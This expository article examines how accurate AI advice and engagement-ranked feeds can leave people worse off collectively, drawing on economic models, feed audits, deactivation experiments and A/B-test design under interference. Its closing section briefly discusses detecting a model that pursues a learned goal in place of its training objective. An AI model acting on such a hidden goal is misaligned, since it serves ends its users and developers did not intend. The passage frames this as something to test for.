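### Making advice less accurate on purpose

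If too much accuracy is harmful, a regulator could limit it, which the model represents as adding random noise to the AI's advice. Lowering the precision from 6 to 1.7, the best level in the table's example, would require noise with a typical size of about 0.65 units. In the long run, 65 percent of decisions would succeed instead of 42 percent. But in the first period the rate would be 75 percent instead of 85, so today's users would do worse for the benefit of later ones.

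A community below the tipping point would also need a temporary ban on AI advice, to make people rebuild their knowledge before the permanent limit starts. The Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary from the MIT centre that published the model, says this two-phase policy is generally necessary. But according to the paper itself, the ban is unnecessary if general knowledge starts high enough, and the limit has no effect if the AI's accuracy is below the best level.

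The case for a ban also depends on how the paper measures welfare. It uses the average over an endless future, which temporary harm does not change. A ten-year ban on medical advice from AI would therefore not lower welfare in the model, however many patients it harmed. A regulator who gave those years any weight might choose a shorter ban or none.

Setting the limit would also be difficult. Under the paper's formula for very large communities, when complete collapse is possible, the best accuracy is at least 80 percent of the level that causes it. A regulator who set the limit 25 percent too high could destroy the knowledge the policy was meant to protect.

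Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, doubt that such limits are politically feasible. No company wants to make its product worse, accuracy is hard to define in a law, and a country that leads in AI has little reason to sign an international agreement. They consider limits within a single profession and usage warnings like those on medicines more realistic. Users have an incentive to switch to a rival that gives them the best advice it can, just as drivers do when an app sends them along the slower road.

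Pooling human knowledge better is a less painful alternative. In the model, it always raises welfare, because people get more from each other's effort and have more reason to make an effort themselves. But how the knowledge is pooled may matter. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, finds in a separate model that replacing specialised local AI systems with a single global one makes learning worse about at least one subject.

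### Other sources of general knowledge

The most damaging criticism of the model targets the assumption, in its basic version, that general knowledge is only a by-product of people solving their own problems. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that many people produce or pass on knowledge as their main activity. She compares them to grandmothers, who in evolutionary anthropology help younger relatives survive after their own childbearing years. Experienced teachers and senior professionals play a similar role, and AI advice to novices doesn't remove their reasons for doing so. Kallel and El Louadi add that AI itself can produce general knowledge, as the protein-structure program AlphaFold has done.

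Both objections amount to adding a source of knowledge that doesn't depend on ordinary users' effort. Acemoglu and colleagues consider such a source in an extension about data generated by AI. They prove that general knowledge then never falls to zero, although more accurate advice still reduces it. Their result covers only knowledge and effort, and the effect on welfare can be very different.

Suppose researchers, teachers or AI systems add one unit of precision to general knowledge in every period of the table's example, a little over a third of what ordinary people's effort contributed before AI. With almost perfect personal advice, 79 percent of decisions would then succeed in the long run, more than in any row of the table. General knowledge would still be lower than without AI advice, but people would be much better off, and there would be no aggregate harm.

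This shows that the harmful result depends on a quantity that nobody has measured. The model could still be right, since the outside source might be smaller or might itself shrink. Experts may stop writing textbooks if nobody reads them, and there will be fewer experts if novices never learn.

Kallel and El Louadi also note that people have feared for human thought since Socrates warned that writing would weaken memory. They concede that AI may be different because it can replace reasoning itself, not only the storage of its results. Their point about elasticity is stronger. Doctors and engineers must train for years whatever AI can do, so their effort may respond to AI much less than a hobbyist's. Acemoglu and colleagues agree that training requirements make collapse less likely. Some fields could therefore lose knowledge while others keep it.

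### When the AI gets worse

In another model, people end up worse off because AI deteriorates. Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, start from the finding that AI models can degrade when developers train them on the output of earlier models. In their model, people work in pairs, and each can do the work themselves, leave it to AI or do nothing. Using AI takes less effort, but the quality of its work falls as more people use it.

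In one numerical example from the paper, each person gets a net benefit of 2.5 when everyone does their own work. The first person to use AI gets 3, because AI work is still as good as human work. Others follow until half the population uses AI, at which point everyone gets 2.25. Baumann and colleagues prove that AI always lowers welfare when people would have done the work without it and some still do.

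This resembles the overcrowded road more than the loss of general knowledge, because the thing people use gets worse as more of them use it. It is also a weaker case of aggregate harm from accurate advice, since the AI's output becomes less accurate. The result rests on the assumption that wider use lowers AI quality overall. So far, AI models have kept improving while AI-written text has spread, perhaps because developers filter their data and find other ways to train.

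### Stack Overflow and Wikipedia

The best-known evidence of declining public knowledge comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. According to Kallel and El Louadi, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that the number of questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared Stack Overflow with similar websites and with regions where access to ChatGPT was restricted, so a general decline in online forums is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

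Acemoglu and colleagues cite a 2025 study that Acemoglu and Ozdaglar co-wrote. It found that people read less and wrote less new material on Wikipedia about subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute. Both results fit the first part of the model, in which people who get good private answers contribute less in public.

They support the rest much less. Programmers may have moved their discussions to private chats or company websites, where researchers can't count them. Some may use the time they save to write better documentation or tackle harder problems, which would add to general knowledge. Studies that find people work faster with AI, for example in customer support, don't settle the matter either, because the model also predicts large gains at first.

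Even a real fall in contributions would not show harm. In the table, effort falls by more than half when AI precision rises from 0 to 1, yet people end up better off. To find the harmful part of the curve, researchers would need to know whether people's decisions get worse as the stock of shared knowledge shrinks, and neither the Stack Overflow nor the Wikipedia figures measure that.

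## Social media feeds as a disputed case

Critics of recommenders mention social media feeds more often than any other example, but feeds are the hardest case to classify. Most large platforms use engagement ranking, which orders posts by a weighted sum of predicted likes, replies and other reactions. Those predictions may well be accurate for each user. Researchers disagree about whether users want the resulting feed and whether it harms anyone besides the user.

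### Three explanations and what they predict

Suppose a feed correctly predicts that someone will reply to attacks on their political party, and so shows them more attacks. There are at least three explanations of what might be wrong with this.

According to the social-cost explanation, users enjoy the arguments and would choose the same posts on reflection, but together these arguments make society more hostile for everyone. According to the proxy explanation, users reply because the posts annoy them, and they would rather see something else. According to the supply explanation, people notice that attacks get replies and write more of them, so even people who don't use the ranked feed see more attacks.

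| Explanation | What users say about the posts | If one user's feed is ranked by stated wishes | If everyone's feed is ranked that way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social cost | They want them | Little changes | Little changes, and society still bears the cost |
| Proxy | They would prefer others | That user is better off | Each user is better off by about as much |
| Supply | They may or may not want them | The effect is small, because the available posts stay the same | The effect is larger, because people gradually post different things |

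Only the social-cost explanation fully describes an aggregate harm, in which the predictions are accurate and users are glad to follow them. The proxy explanation describes outer misalignment, which harms each user separately. The supply explanation is compatible with both and adds a way for one person's feed to affect other people. All three may be partly true, and political posts may need a different explanation from holiday photos.

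### Do people want what they engage with?

*Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared what X showed people with what they said they cared about. In September and October 2024, 715 American X users installed a browser extension that recorded two feeds. "Following" contains posts from accounts the user follows, while X's algorithm selects the posts in "For You". Participants also answered a survey about 19 basic values, such as caring and tradition. A language model trained on human judgements labelled the values each post expressed, and the researchers estimated which values made a post from a followed account more likely to reach For You.

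They measured agreement with a rank correlation. It is 1 if two lists put the values in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. Between people's own values and those in posts from accounts they followed, it was 0.30. Between their own values and those the algorithm amplified, it was −0.15. The participants' behaviour over the next 24 hours suggests a reason:

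| Agreement with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts the algorithm amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts the user reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts the user liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts the user replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People mostly liked and reposted posts they agreed with, but they also replied to posts they disagreed with. Replies were only 6.8 percent of recorded engagement, but the code the company published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. At that weight, a 2 percent chance of a reply adds more to a post's score than a 50 percent chance of a like. Epstein and colleagues suspect a loop in which Democrats in particular argue with posts they dislike, and the algorithm then shows them more of those posts.

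The study did not test the loop itself, and its evidence on replies is thin. It covered 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, so 6.8 percent would be about 65 replies. A second study found a similar result for Democrats but a very slightly positive correlation for Republicans. A negative correlation also does not prove that people dislike their feeds, since someone who places little value on tradition may still want to know what traditionalists are saying.

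A former X executive has since supported part of the explanation. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Nikita Bier, the company's former head of product, wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest cause of people seeing "ragebait", posts that provoke anger. He added that X had recently multiplied the predictor's weight by 15 for friends' posts, which reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude. The only source for that figure is Bier, who worked on the product. If he is right, X removed most of the problem by changing a weight, without making any prediction more accurate, as one would expect if the proxy explanation is correct.

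For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues asked people about individual posts instead of general values. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users judged all the tweets in random order, without knowing which feed each came from. The table gives the differences between the two feeds in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much the answers vary. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

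| The algorithm's tweets compared with the most recent ones | Difference (SD) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Hostility toward the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of those opponents afterwards | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

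The last two rows show that users wanted the algorithm's political tweets less than the ones they would have seen without it, but slightly preferred its choices overall. Engagement therefore looks like a poor proxy for which political tweets people want to see on Twitter, but a passable one for the rest of the feed.

*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes a common objection to such audits, that an algorithm may only reflect preferences it has learned from users. Asking users about each tweet answers much of that objection. It is harder to establish that people's survey answers are a better guide to their interests than their behaviour, but *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* provides some evidence that they are. People were more likely to choose recommendations based on what they actually wanted, and enjoyed them more. But they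 felt better off with recommendations based on what they ideally wanted, and were more willing to pay for that service. The proxy explanation predicts this kind of improvement, made one user at a time.

### What a better proxy would leave unsolved

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed that gave users what they said they wanted. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if not, then filled the feed with the ten highest scorers out of about twenty.

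This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but it was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the user's political opponents. Attacks on the user's own side were rarer than in Twitter's feed, while attacks on the other side were about as common. Users did not have measurably better opinions of their opponents after reading it than after reading Twitter's feed.

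That gives some support to the social-cost explanation. Once the proxy improves, people get more of what they want, including attacks on their opponents. The result resembles Shah's imaginary feed, in which people ask for examples of how terrible the other side is. Epstein similarly worries that his group's own tool, which re-ranks feeds by users' stated values, could lead to feeds that do little more than echo personal tastes, according to Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026).

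The simulation drew on a small pool of tweets, about half of which the algorithm had picked for engagement. Users might have welcomed polite posts from opponents if there had been more of them. The conflict between what users want and what is good for society may also be milder than it looks. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply and the feed did not become more one-sided. Many users evidently did not mind losing the attacks. The audit measured readers' reactions to single tweets, so it can't show what a country would lose if such feeds were widespread.

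### What students would pay for everyone to leave

An experiment on quitting social media gives more direct evidence of a collective loss. In 2023, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked American college students to put a price on four weeks without TikTok or Instagram. The main results cover 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users, who answered three questions:

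- How much would you need to be paid to deactivate your account while everyone else stays?
- How much would you need if the researchers had also asked all the other participating students at your university to deactivate theirs for money?
- Would you have all participating students deactivate, including yourself, and how much would you pay or need to be paid for that?

The researchers gave students a reason to answer honestly. For the first question, they told students that a computer would generate an offer and that they would select one student from each university. If the selected student had asked for less than the offer, the student would be paid the full offer for leaving, but a student who had asked for more would keep their account and get nothing. A student's answer affected whether they would leave but not how much they would be paid for leaving, so exaggerating could only make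 them miss an offer they would have accepted.

| Average for four weeks | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed when others have also been asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |

About 60 percent of the TikTok users and 46 percent of the Instagram users would pay for everyone to leave the platform, yet around nine in ten wanted money to leave by themselves.

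These answers are consistent because the questions compare using the app with two different alternatives. Let u(x, X) be how well a student does, where x is 1 if the student uses TikTok and 0 if not, and X is the share of other students who use it. Set u(0, 0), a campus without TikTok, at zero. For the average user,

u(1, X) − u(0, X) = 55, from the question about leaving alone, and

u(1, X) − u(0, 0) = −24, from the question about everyone leaving.

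It follows that u(0, X) = −79. Compared with a campus without TikTok, the average user is $24 worse off when everyone uses it, but would be $79 worse off as the only one to leave. The average user is therefore $55 better off staying. Looking only at that $55 would suggest that TikTok benefits its users, just as looking only at the time the navigation app saves each commuter would suggest that it shortens the average commute.

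A lack of self-control can't easily explain the gap, because the student spends four weeks without TikTok in both cases, and only what the other students do differs. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports that, among students who kept using a platform they wished to see deactivated, 40 percent of those on TikTok and 76 percent of those on Instagram gave fear of missing out as their main reason.

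Among TikTok nonusers, 83 percent would also pay to have the platform deactivated across campus. Including them raises the average payment from $24 to $43, which implies that nonusers alone would pay about $64 on average if each respondent counts equally. That is fairly close to the $79 that users would lose by staying away, although the two amounts come from different groups. The Instagram sample had only 25 nonusers, too few to conclude much.

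To check whether students simply dislike technology companies, the researchers asked 272 other students about navigation apps such as Google Maps. These students valued the apps even when the alternative was for everyone to give them up, and only 5 percent would have preferred a world without them, so a general dislike of technology is an unlikely explanation. However, the method can only detect losses that people notice. The hundred commuters might rate their app just as highly, since the screen doesn't show how much the other drivers are delaying them.

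### How far the result reaches

Only 57 percent of the TikTok users and 46 percent of the Instagram users who began the survey agreed to take part in a deactivation study. Those who refused probably valued the platforms more, but 39 percent of the Instagram users who refused still said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57 percent of those who agreed. Participants were also not sure that the campus-wide deactivation would happen, and those in the Instagram survey put the chance at about 45 percent. Participants who thought it more likely valued the platform's existence even less, so this doubt may have made the loss from the platform's existence look smaller than it was.

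Sixty percent of TikTok users would pay for everyone to take a four-week break from the platform, but only 33 percent said they would prefer to live in a world without it. Some students may want a temporary break from TikTok without wanting it permanently removed.

The result meets three of the four conditions for aggregate harm. Each user gains by staying, the group loses compared with a named baseline, and the loss comes from what other people do. The experiment did not test the remaining condition, accurate predictions, because it never changed how the platforms ranked posts. A chronological Instagram feed might also make people afraid of missing out. The study is good evidence that a popular platform can make its users worse off as a group, but it does not show how much of that loss comes from how the feed ranks posts.

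### What people post

The supply explanation has two parts: ranking has to reward certain posts, and people have to respond by writing more of them.

There is plenty of evidence that social media rewards partisan attacks. *Social media rewards politicians for negative partisan attacks, study finds* (Petrova, 2026) reports on an analysis of millions of posts by members of the US Congress, in which partisan attacks got far more engagement than posts about legislative achievements. An algorithm that ranks by engagement will tend to show such attacks to more people. But politicians attacked each other before feeds existed, and evidence of a reward does not show how many more attacks they write because of it.

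An experiment with ordinary users provides evidence that people respond to what they see. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to hide toxic posts and comments from randomly chosen people on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. "Toxic" means rude, disrespectful or hostile, and 742 people took part in the summer of 2022, according to one of the researchers in ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025). In an early draft, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues (2023) reported that 6.6 percent of the content users saw was classed as toxic.

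People who saw less toxic content spent less time on the platforms and saw fewer advertisements, so a company that removed it would probably lose money. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues also found that these people's posts became less toxic. This second effect matters more for the supply explanation because one person's posts appear in other people's feeds. If reading hostile posts makes people write them, a ranking rule that favours hostile posts can spread them to people who never engage with them.

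The experiment shows imitation, which is only one way for supply to change. It did not test whether people write hostile posts to win attention, and it hid posts instead of ranking them differently. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues more broadly that engagement ranking is a "selection environment" that rewards some messages, teaches people what spreads, and gradually changes the information available to everyone. The article, a commentary from November 2026, is more a proposal about what researchers should study than a measurement. Milli and colleagues make the related point about their own audit that if Twitter's users had already learned to write what the algorithm rewards, the most recent tweets would also have become angrier, and the comparison would understate the algorithm's effect.

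### Experiments on political attitudes

The best-known feed experiments took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. Academics working with Meta, which owns both platforms, replaced some users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones for up to three months. The chronological feeds changed the political content people saw and reduced the time they spent on the platforms, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or polarisation.

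In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) suspected that turning an algorithm off might not undo its effects. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. Around a quarter of them had already been using the chronological feed, so the researchers could study the effect of turning the algorithm on as well as off.

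| Outcome | Algorithm turned on (SD) | Algorithm turned off (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| Partisanship and dislike of the other party | 0.00 | 0.00 |

All the effects of turning the algorithm on, except the last one, are unlikely to be due to chance, while the effects of turning it off could all be due to chance. The effects are small, but some are visible in the raw answers. Among people who started with the chronological feed, 41 percent of those who switched to the algorithm had a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, compared with 33 percent of those who did not switch.

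Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people followed. The algorithm showed more posts by political activists and fewer by news organisations, and it led some people to follow conservative activists, whose posts would still have appeared in a chronological feed. After the experiment, the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm contained 60 percent more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of those who had not. Most of the people whose algorithm the researchers turned off had probably followed such accounts since long before the study began, and they kept following them.

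This could explain why the Meta experiments found nothing. Alternatively, people who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from other users in ways that make them easier to influence. Adjusting for age, education and similar characteristics did not remove the asymmetry, though it can't rule out differences in personality. The results for turning the algorithm on also come from only about 1,200 people.

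Dislike of the other party did not change in either direction. It did change in another experiment on X that Gauthier and colleagues cite, in which researchers moved posts expressing partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes up or down in people's feeds. X's own algorithm may change the mix of posts less than the researchers did, or seven weeks may be too short for it to affect this dislike.

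None of this shows an aggregate harm. A shift toward conservative opinions isn't in itself a loss to the group, any more than a shift toward liberal ones would be. The shift also happened to people individually, when their own feeds changed. If the new followers of conservative activists like what they read, they got what they wanted, and the experiment did not test whether society is worse off as a result.

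### What a null result can and cannot show

The Meta experiments compared people who had different feeds but lived in the same country and read posts by the same authors. If years of ranking had made those authors angrier, people in both groups would have read angrier posts, so comparing the groups would not have revealed this effect.

In a hypothetical example, a ranked feed shows hostile posts 1.5 times as often as a chronological one. In one network, people imitate what they read, so the hostile share of their posts is 2 percent plus half the hostile share of what they see. If everyone uses the ranked feed, hostile posts settle at 8 percent of posts written and 12 percent of posts seen. In another network, people don't imitate what they read, and 8 percent of posts are hostile whatever feed people use.

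| Hostile share of posts seen | People imitate | People don't imitate |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has the ranked feed | 12% | 12% |
| One user switches to chronological | 8% for that user | 8% for that user |
| Everyone switches to chronological | 4% | 8% |

An experiment on a few users would find the same drop in both networks, from 12 to 8 percent. If that drop is too small to change anyone's attitudes, the experiment would find no effect on attitudes. But in the network with imitation, switching everyone would eventually reduce hostile posts to a third of their former share, which might change attitudes. A null result for individuals therefore doesn't rule out a collective effect.

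It isn't evidence for one either, because two groups will have similar attitudes whether feeds have changed everyone equally or changed nobody. Clementson is right that weak effects on individual beliefs are compatible with serious risks to the supply of information, but they are equally compatible with no risk. Evidence about what people post is more useful. In the example, the user who switches also posts less hostile content, with the share falling from 8 to 6 percent, but only if people imitate. The experiment that hid toxic posts found a change of this kind, although a change in one person's posts does not show how far it would spread through a network.

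Population-level measures can also hide changes in individual opinions. *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics* (Pagan and Lanzetti, 2024) describes a model the two built with Florian Dörfler and introduces it with an example. Opinions are spread evenly from −1 (very liberal) to 1 (very conservative). If everyone switches to the opposite opinion, the average person moves by 1, half the width of the scale, but the spread of opinions across the population stays the same.

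In the model itself, each person's next opinion is a weighted average of three things:

next opinion = α × original opinion + β × current opinion + (1 − α − β) × recommended post.

With α = 0.1 and β = 0.6, someone whose opinion starts at 0.2 moves to 0.44 after seeing a post at 1. The recommender mostly repeats whatever got the best response from that person, but at fixed intervals it tries something random. When people have no lasting attachment to their original opinions (α = 0), the settings that move individuals most change the overall distribution least, and vice versa. This inverse relationship weakens at α = 0.1 and disappears at 0.2, so it depends on how stubborn people are. Pagan and Lanzetti say they lack the data to validate the model.

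They also point out that a population can't change if no individual in it changes. This doesn't make the Meta results evidence against a collective effect, because those results show only that people with one feed did not end up measurably different, on average, from people with the other. Both groups could have changed together, and within each group some people could have moved left while others moved right.

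## Evidence that would tell the explanations apart

The experiments on political attitudes compared people who had different feeds but read posts by the same authors, so they could not detect a change that affected everyone. Most experiments that companies run have the same weakness. Better designs exist, and a few other tests can help show whether a loss comes from interaction between users, a poor proxy, bad data or a goal the model learned in training.

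### Why an ordinary A/B test can mislead

An A/B test gives a new version of a product to randomly chosen users, keeps the old version for the rest and compares the two groups. The difference between the groups predicts the effect of switching everyone only when one person's treatment does not affect another person's outcome. Statisticians call effects of one person's treatment on another's outcome interference, and the "stable unit treatment value assumption" rules them out. An aggregate harm always breaks this assumption, because the loss reaches people through one another's choices.

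Suppose a random half of the commuters in the narrow-lane case get the app. Those who follow it average 45 minutes and the rest average 53, so an A/B test would show a saving of 8 minutes, even though giving the app to everyone would lengthen the average trip by 14.5 minutes.

Spang, Hannan and colleagues (2021) produced a similar error in a laboratory in *Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks*. Ten programs sent data over one link, and each opened either one or two connections. The link divided its capacity equally among connections, so a program with two always got twice as much as a program with one. But when all ten programs used two, each got the same capacity as when they all used one, and they had to resend more lost data. In another test, one method of managing traffic looked 150 percent faster than its rival when few programs used it and 75 percent slower when most did. When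 every program used the same method, speeds were the same with either one.

Interference can also hide a benefit. During the Covid-19 pandemic, streaming services lowered the data rate of their videos, and measurements showed less congestion on some networks. But in a Netflix A/B test, the limited streams got 5 percent less throughput and 5 percent more delay than the others. Both groups shared the same links, so streams without the limit could use whatever capacity the limited ones freed. Spang and colleagues confirmed that the limit reduced congestion by running different experiments on two similar, reliably congested links.

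### Varying the share of people treated

A saturation design measures interference, the effect of one person's treatment on other people, which an A/B test misses. Researchers randomly assign each area a share of its people to treat, then randomly choose who in the area gets the treatment. Cai, Pouget-Abadie and Airoldi (2022), in *Optimizing Randomized and Deterministic Saturation Designs under Interference*, point out that two familiar designs are special cases. Using the same share everywhere gives an ordinary trial repeated in each area, and using only 0 and 100 percent gives a cluster-randomised trial. Without interference, one of those two is the best saturation design, but with interference an intermediate mix of shares may be better.

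Let T(p) be the average outcome of treated people in areas where a share p gets the treatment, and C(p) the average outcome of untreated people there. T(0) is the outcome of one treated person in an area where nobody else gets the treatment. Four quantities follow:

- **Direct effect:** D(p) = T(p) − C(p)
- **Spillover on untreated people:** S_C(p) = C(p) − C(0)
- **Spillover on treated people:** S_T(p) = T(p) − T(0)
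- **Effect of full adoption:** F = T(1) − C(0) = D(0) + S_T(1)

Suppose an app shows taxi drivers where passengers are waiting. The invented figures below are hourly earnings after fuel, in dollars.

| Share with the app | Drivers with it | Drivers without it | Direct effect | Spillover, with app | Spillover, without app | Average, all drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One driver | 26 | 20 | +6 | 0 | 0 | 20.00 |
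| 25% | 24 | 19 | +5 | −2 | −1 | 20.25 |
| 50% | 22 | 18 | +4 | −4 | −2 | 20.00 |
| 75% | 20 | 17 | +3 | −6 | −3 | 19.25 |
| 100% | 18 | none | none | −8 | none | 18.00 |

An A/B test in one city would measure a gain of $3 to $6, depending on the share of drivers with the app. But full adoption costs each driver $2, because the first driver's gain of $6 is smaller than the $8 that drivers lose once everyone heads for the same streets. To measure that loss, researchers need to compare cities where nobody has the app with cities where nearly everyone does. Pappalardo and colleagues describe a simulation of 2,000 taxis in which average revenue fell as more taxis got algorithmic tools.

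If the effects change in a straight line, researchers can estimate all four quantities from one equation:

outcome = a + αd + βp + γdp,

where d is 1 for a treated person and 0 for anyone else. The direct effect on a lone user is α. As the share p rises, untreated people's outcomes change at the rate β and treated people's at β + γ. Full adoption changes the average outcome by α + β + γ, which for the taxis is 6 − 4 − 4 = −2. Altmann and colleagues fitted an equation of this kind to the Danish job trial. For the recommendations, the three estimates add up to 18,412 + 7,915 − 26,198 = 129 kroner, less than a tenth of a percent of average yearly earnings. No area advised everyone, so that figure extends the line slightly beyond the data.

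### Markets that do not divide into areas

Travellers often compare homes across a whole region, so a higher fee on one home sends some guests to others. An A/B test then counts the same booking twice, as a loss for the treated home and a gain for the untreated one. Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization*, measured this error at Airbnb. They grouped similar homes into clusters. In a quarter of the clusters, they randomly assigned higher fees to individual homes, and in the rest to whole clusters. At least 19.76 percent of the drop in bookings measured in the individual design was due to interference, meaning the effect of one home's fee on another's bookings. The interference probably came from guests switching between homes rather than hosts reacting to each other, since only 21.3 percent of hosts looked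 at another local listing's page in a month.

Cluster randomisation reduces the error but lowers statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect. Homes in one cluster share weather, events and competition, so each extra home adds less information. If each cluster has m homes whose outcomes have correlation ρ, the variance of the estimate rises by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 10,000 homes in clusters of 100 and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 5.95, and the experiment is only as informative as one with about 1,700 unrelated homes.

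*Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments* (Holtz, Lobel and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper on the same research, shows how much this matters for personal advice. Airbnb suggests prices meant to serve each host's own goals, not those of hosts as a group. The researchers tested a new algorithm that suggested higher prices on average. Listings with the new suggestions lost bookings when the researchers randomised individual listings, but the loss was smaller and could have been due to chance when they randomised clusters. They estimated that interference caused 54 percent of the apparent effect, but the experiment was too weak to rule out no interference.

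Two-sided randomisation is another option. *Experimental Design in Two-Sided Platforms* (Johari, Li and Liskovich, 2020) proposes a version in which a platform randomises both customers and listings, and a change such as larger photos appears only when a treated customer views a treated listing. Listings with small photos compete against larger ones when a treated customer searches, but not when an untreated customer does. The difference in their bookings between the two groups of customers shows how much business the larger photos take from them. In the paper's model, suitable versions have no bias when the market is extremely unbalanced in either direction, and fairly little in between.

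This works only for changes that a platform can show to some pairs of customers and listings and not others, so it can't test a new price that applies to every customer. A switchback design can, because it switches the whole market between the old version and the new one, but someone who searches for a week before booking will see both versions.

Researchers also have to choose how many people or listings to treat. In *Interference, Bias, and Variance in Two-Sided Marketplace Experimentation* (2021), Li, Zhao and Johari find that treating the share that gives the least bias can make the estimate noisier. Statisticians are trying to recover some of the lost statistical power, for example by choosing the design and the analysis method together, as in *Robust Signal Maximization in Spillover Experiments* (2026).

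### Seven tests

A saturation trial can show that a loss (the shortfall per user against a stated baseline) grows with adoption, but finding out why requires further tests. The table covers five explanations: interaction between users, a wrong proxy, bad labels or data, a goal that the model learned in place of its training objective, and a retraining loop, in which a system changes people's behaviour and then learns from the result.

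| Test | Interaction between users | Wrong proxy | Bad labels or data | Learned goal | Retraining loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serve a single user | Loss disappears | Loss stays | Loss stays | Loss stays | Loss shrinks if it came through other users' data |
| Raise adoption, same model | Loss grows | No change | No change | No change | No change |
| Train on users' considered judgement | Loss stays | Loss disappears | Loss stays | Loss may stay | Loss may stay |
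| Correct the labels and data | Loss stays | Loss stays | Loss disappears | Loss may stay | Loss may return with retraining |
| Make the predictor more accurate, same target | Congestion stays, monoculture loss shrinks | Loss stays or grows | Loss stays if the labels are still wrong | Loss may stay | Loss may stay |
| Freeze retraining | Loss stays | Loss stays | Loss stays | Loss stays | Loss stops growing |
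| Make the learned goal and the objective conflict | Model follows the objective | Model follows the objective | Model follows the objective | Model follows the learned goal | Model follows the objective |

The test of considered judgement has to rely on users' judgements of their own outcomes. If engineers trained the commuters' app to minimise total travel time and drivers followed its advice, the loss would disappear, which would wrongly suggest that the proxy had caused it. All hundred drivers would still agree, after thinking it over, that the original app had shown them the faster road that morning, so a better measure of each driver's own interest would not change the advice.

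To test whether accuracy reduces variety, researchers have to improve the predictions for every group of users. With the shrinkage in Chang and Ugander's model, an experimenter might conclude that accuracy had reduced variety even though people with unusual tastes were getting worse predictions.

Freezing one recommender while another keeps learning is difficult because the two often share data. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, found signs of this in an experiment where a large recommender promoted recent posts in some countries. In countries without the change, users engaged more with the promoted posts if their country's content overlapped more with that of the treated countries. A company can train each recommender only on its own users' data, but having less data may itself make a recommender worse.

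The conflict test needs a situation where pursuing the suspected goal and pursuing the training objective would lead to different actions. If an assistant may have learned to look for crowded restaurants instead of good ones, researchers should test it in a city where the crowded ones are bad. One poor choice could be a mistake, but a learned goal is more plausible if the assistant finds the crowded restaurants in many cities, even when they are well hidden. Krueger and colleagues use similar reasoning in their unit tests for the incentive to change users.

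### When the tests give the wrong answer

Better predictions can remove some harms that come from interaction, such as the monoculture loss, but not others, such as the crowding in the commuters' lane. A loss that shrinks as accuracy improves could therefore come from bad predictions alone or from many firms sharing them. Varying the number of firms that use the predictor would help distinguish these causes, because the monoculture loss can occur only when at least two firms use it.

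A proxy can also get worse as adoption rises. Suppose a news app ranks articles by expected clicks. When 5 percent of readers use it, publishers ignore it, and readers are glad they opened 80 percent of the articles they clicked. When 80 percent of readers use it, publishers write headlines to attract clicks, and the figure falls to 50 percent. The loss grows with adoption, as it would with congestion, but a better proxy would reduce it. To detect this, researchers can measure how often readers are glad they clicked at each adoption rate, after giving publishers time to change their headlines.

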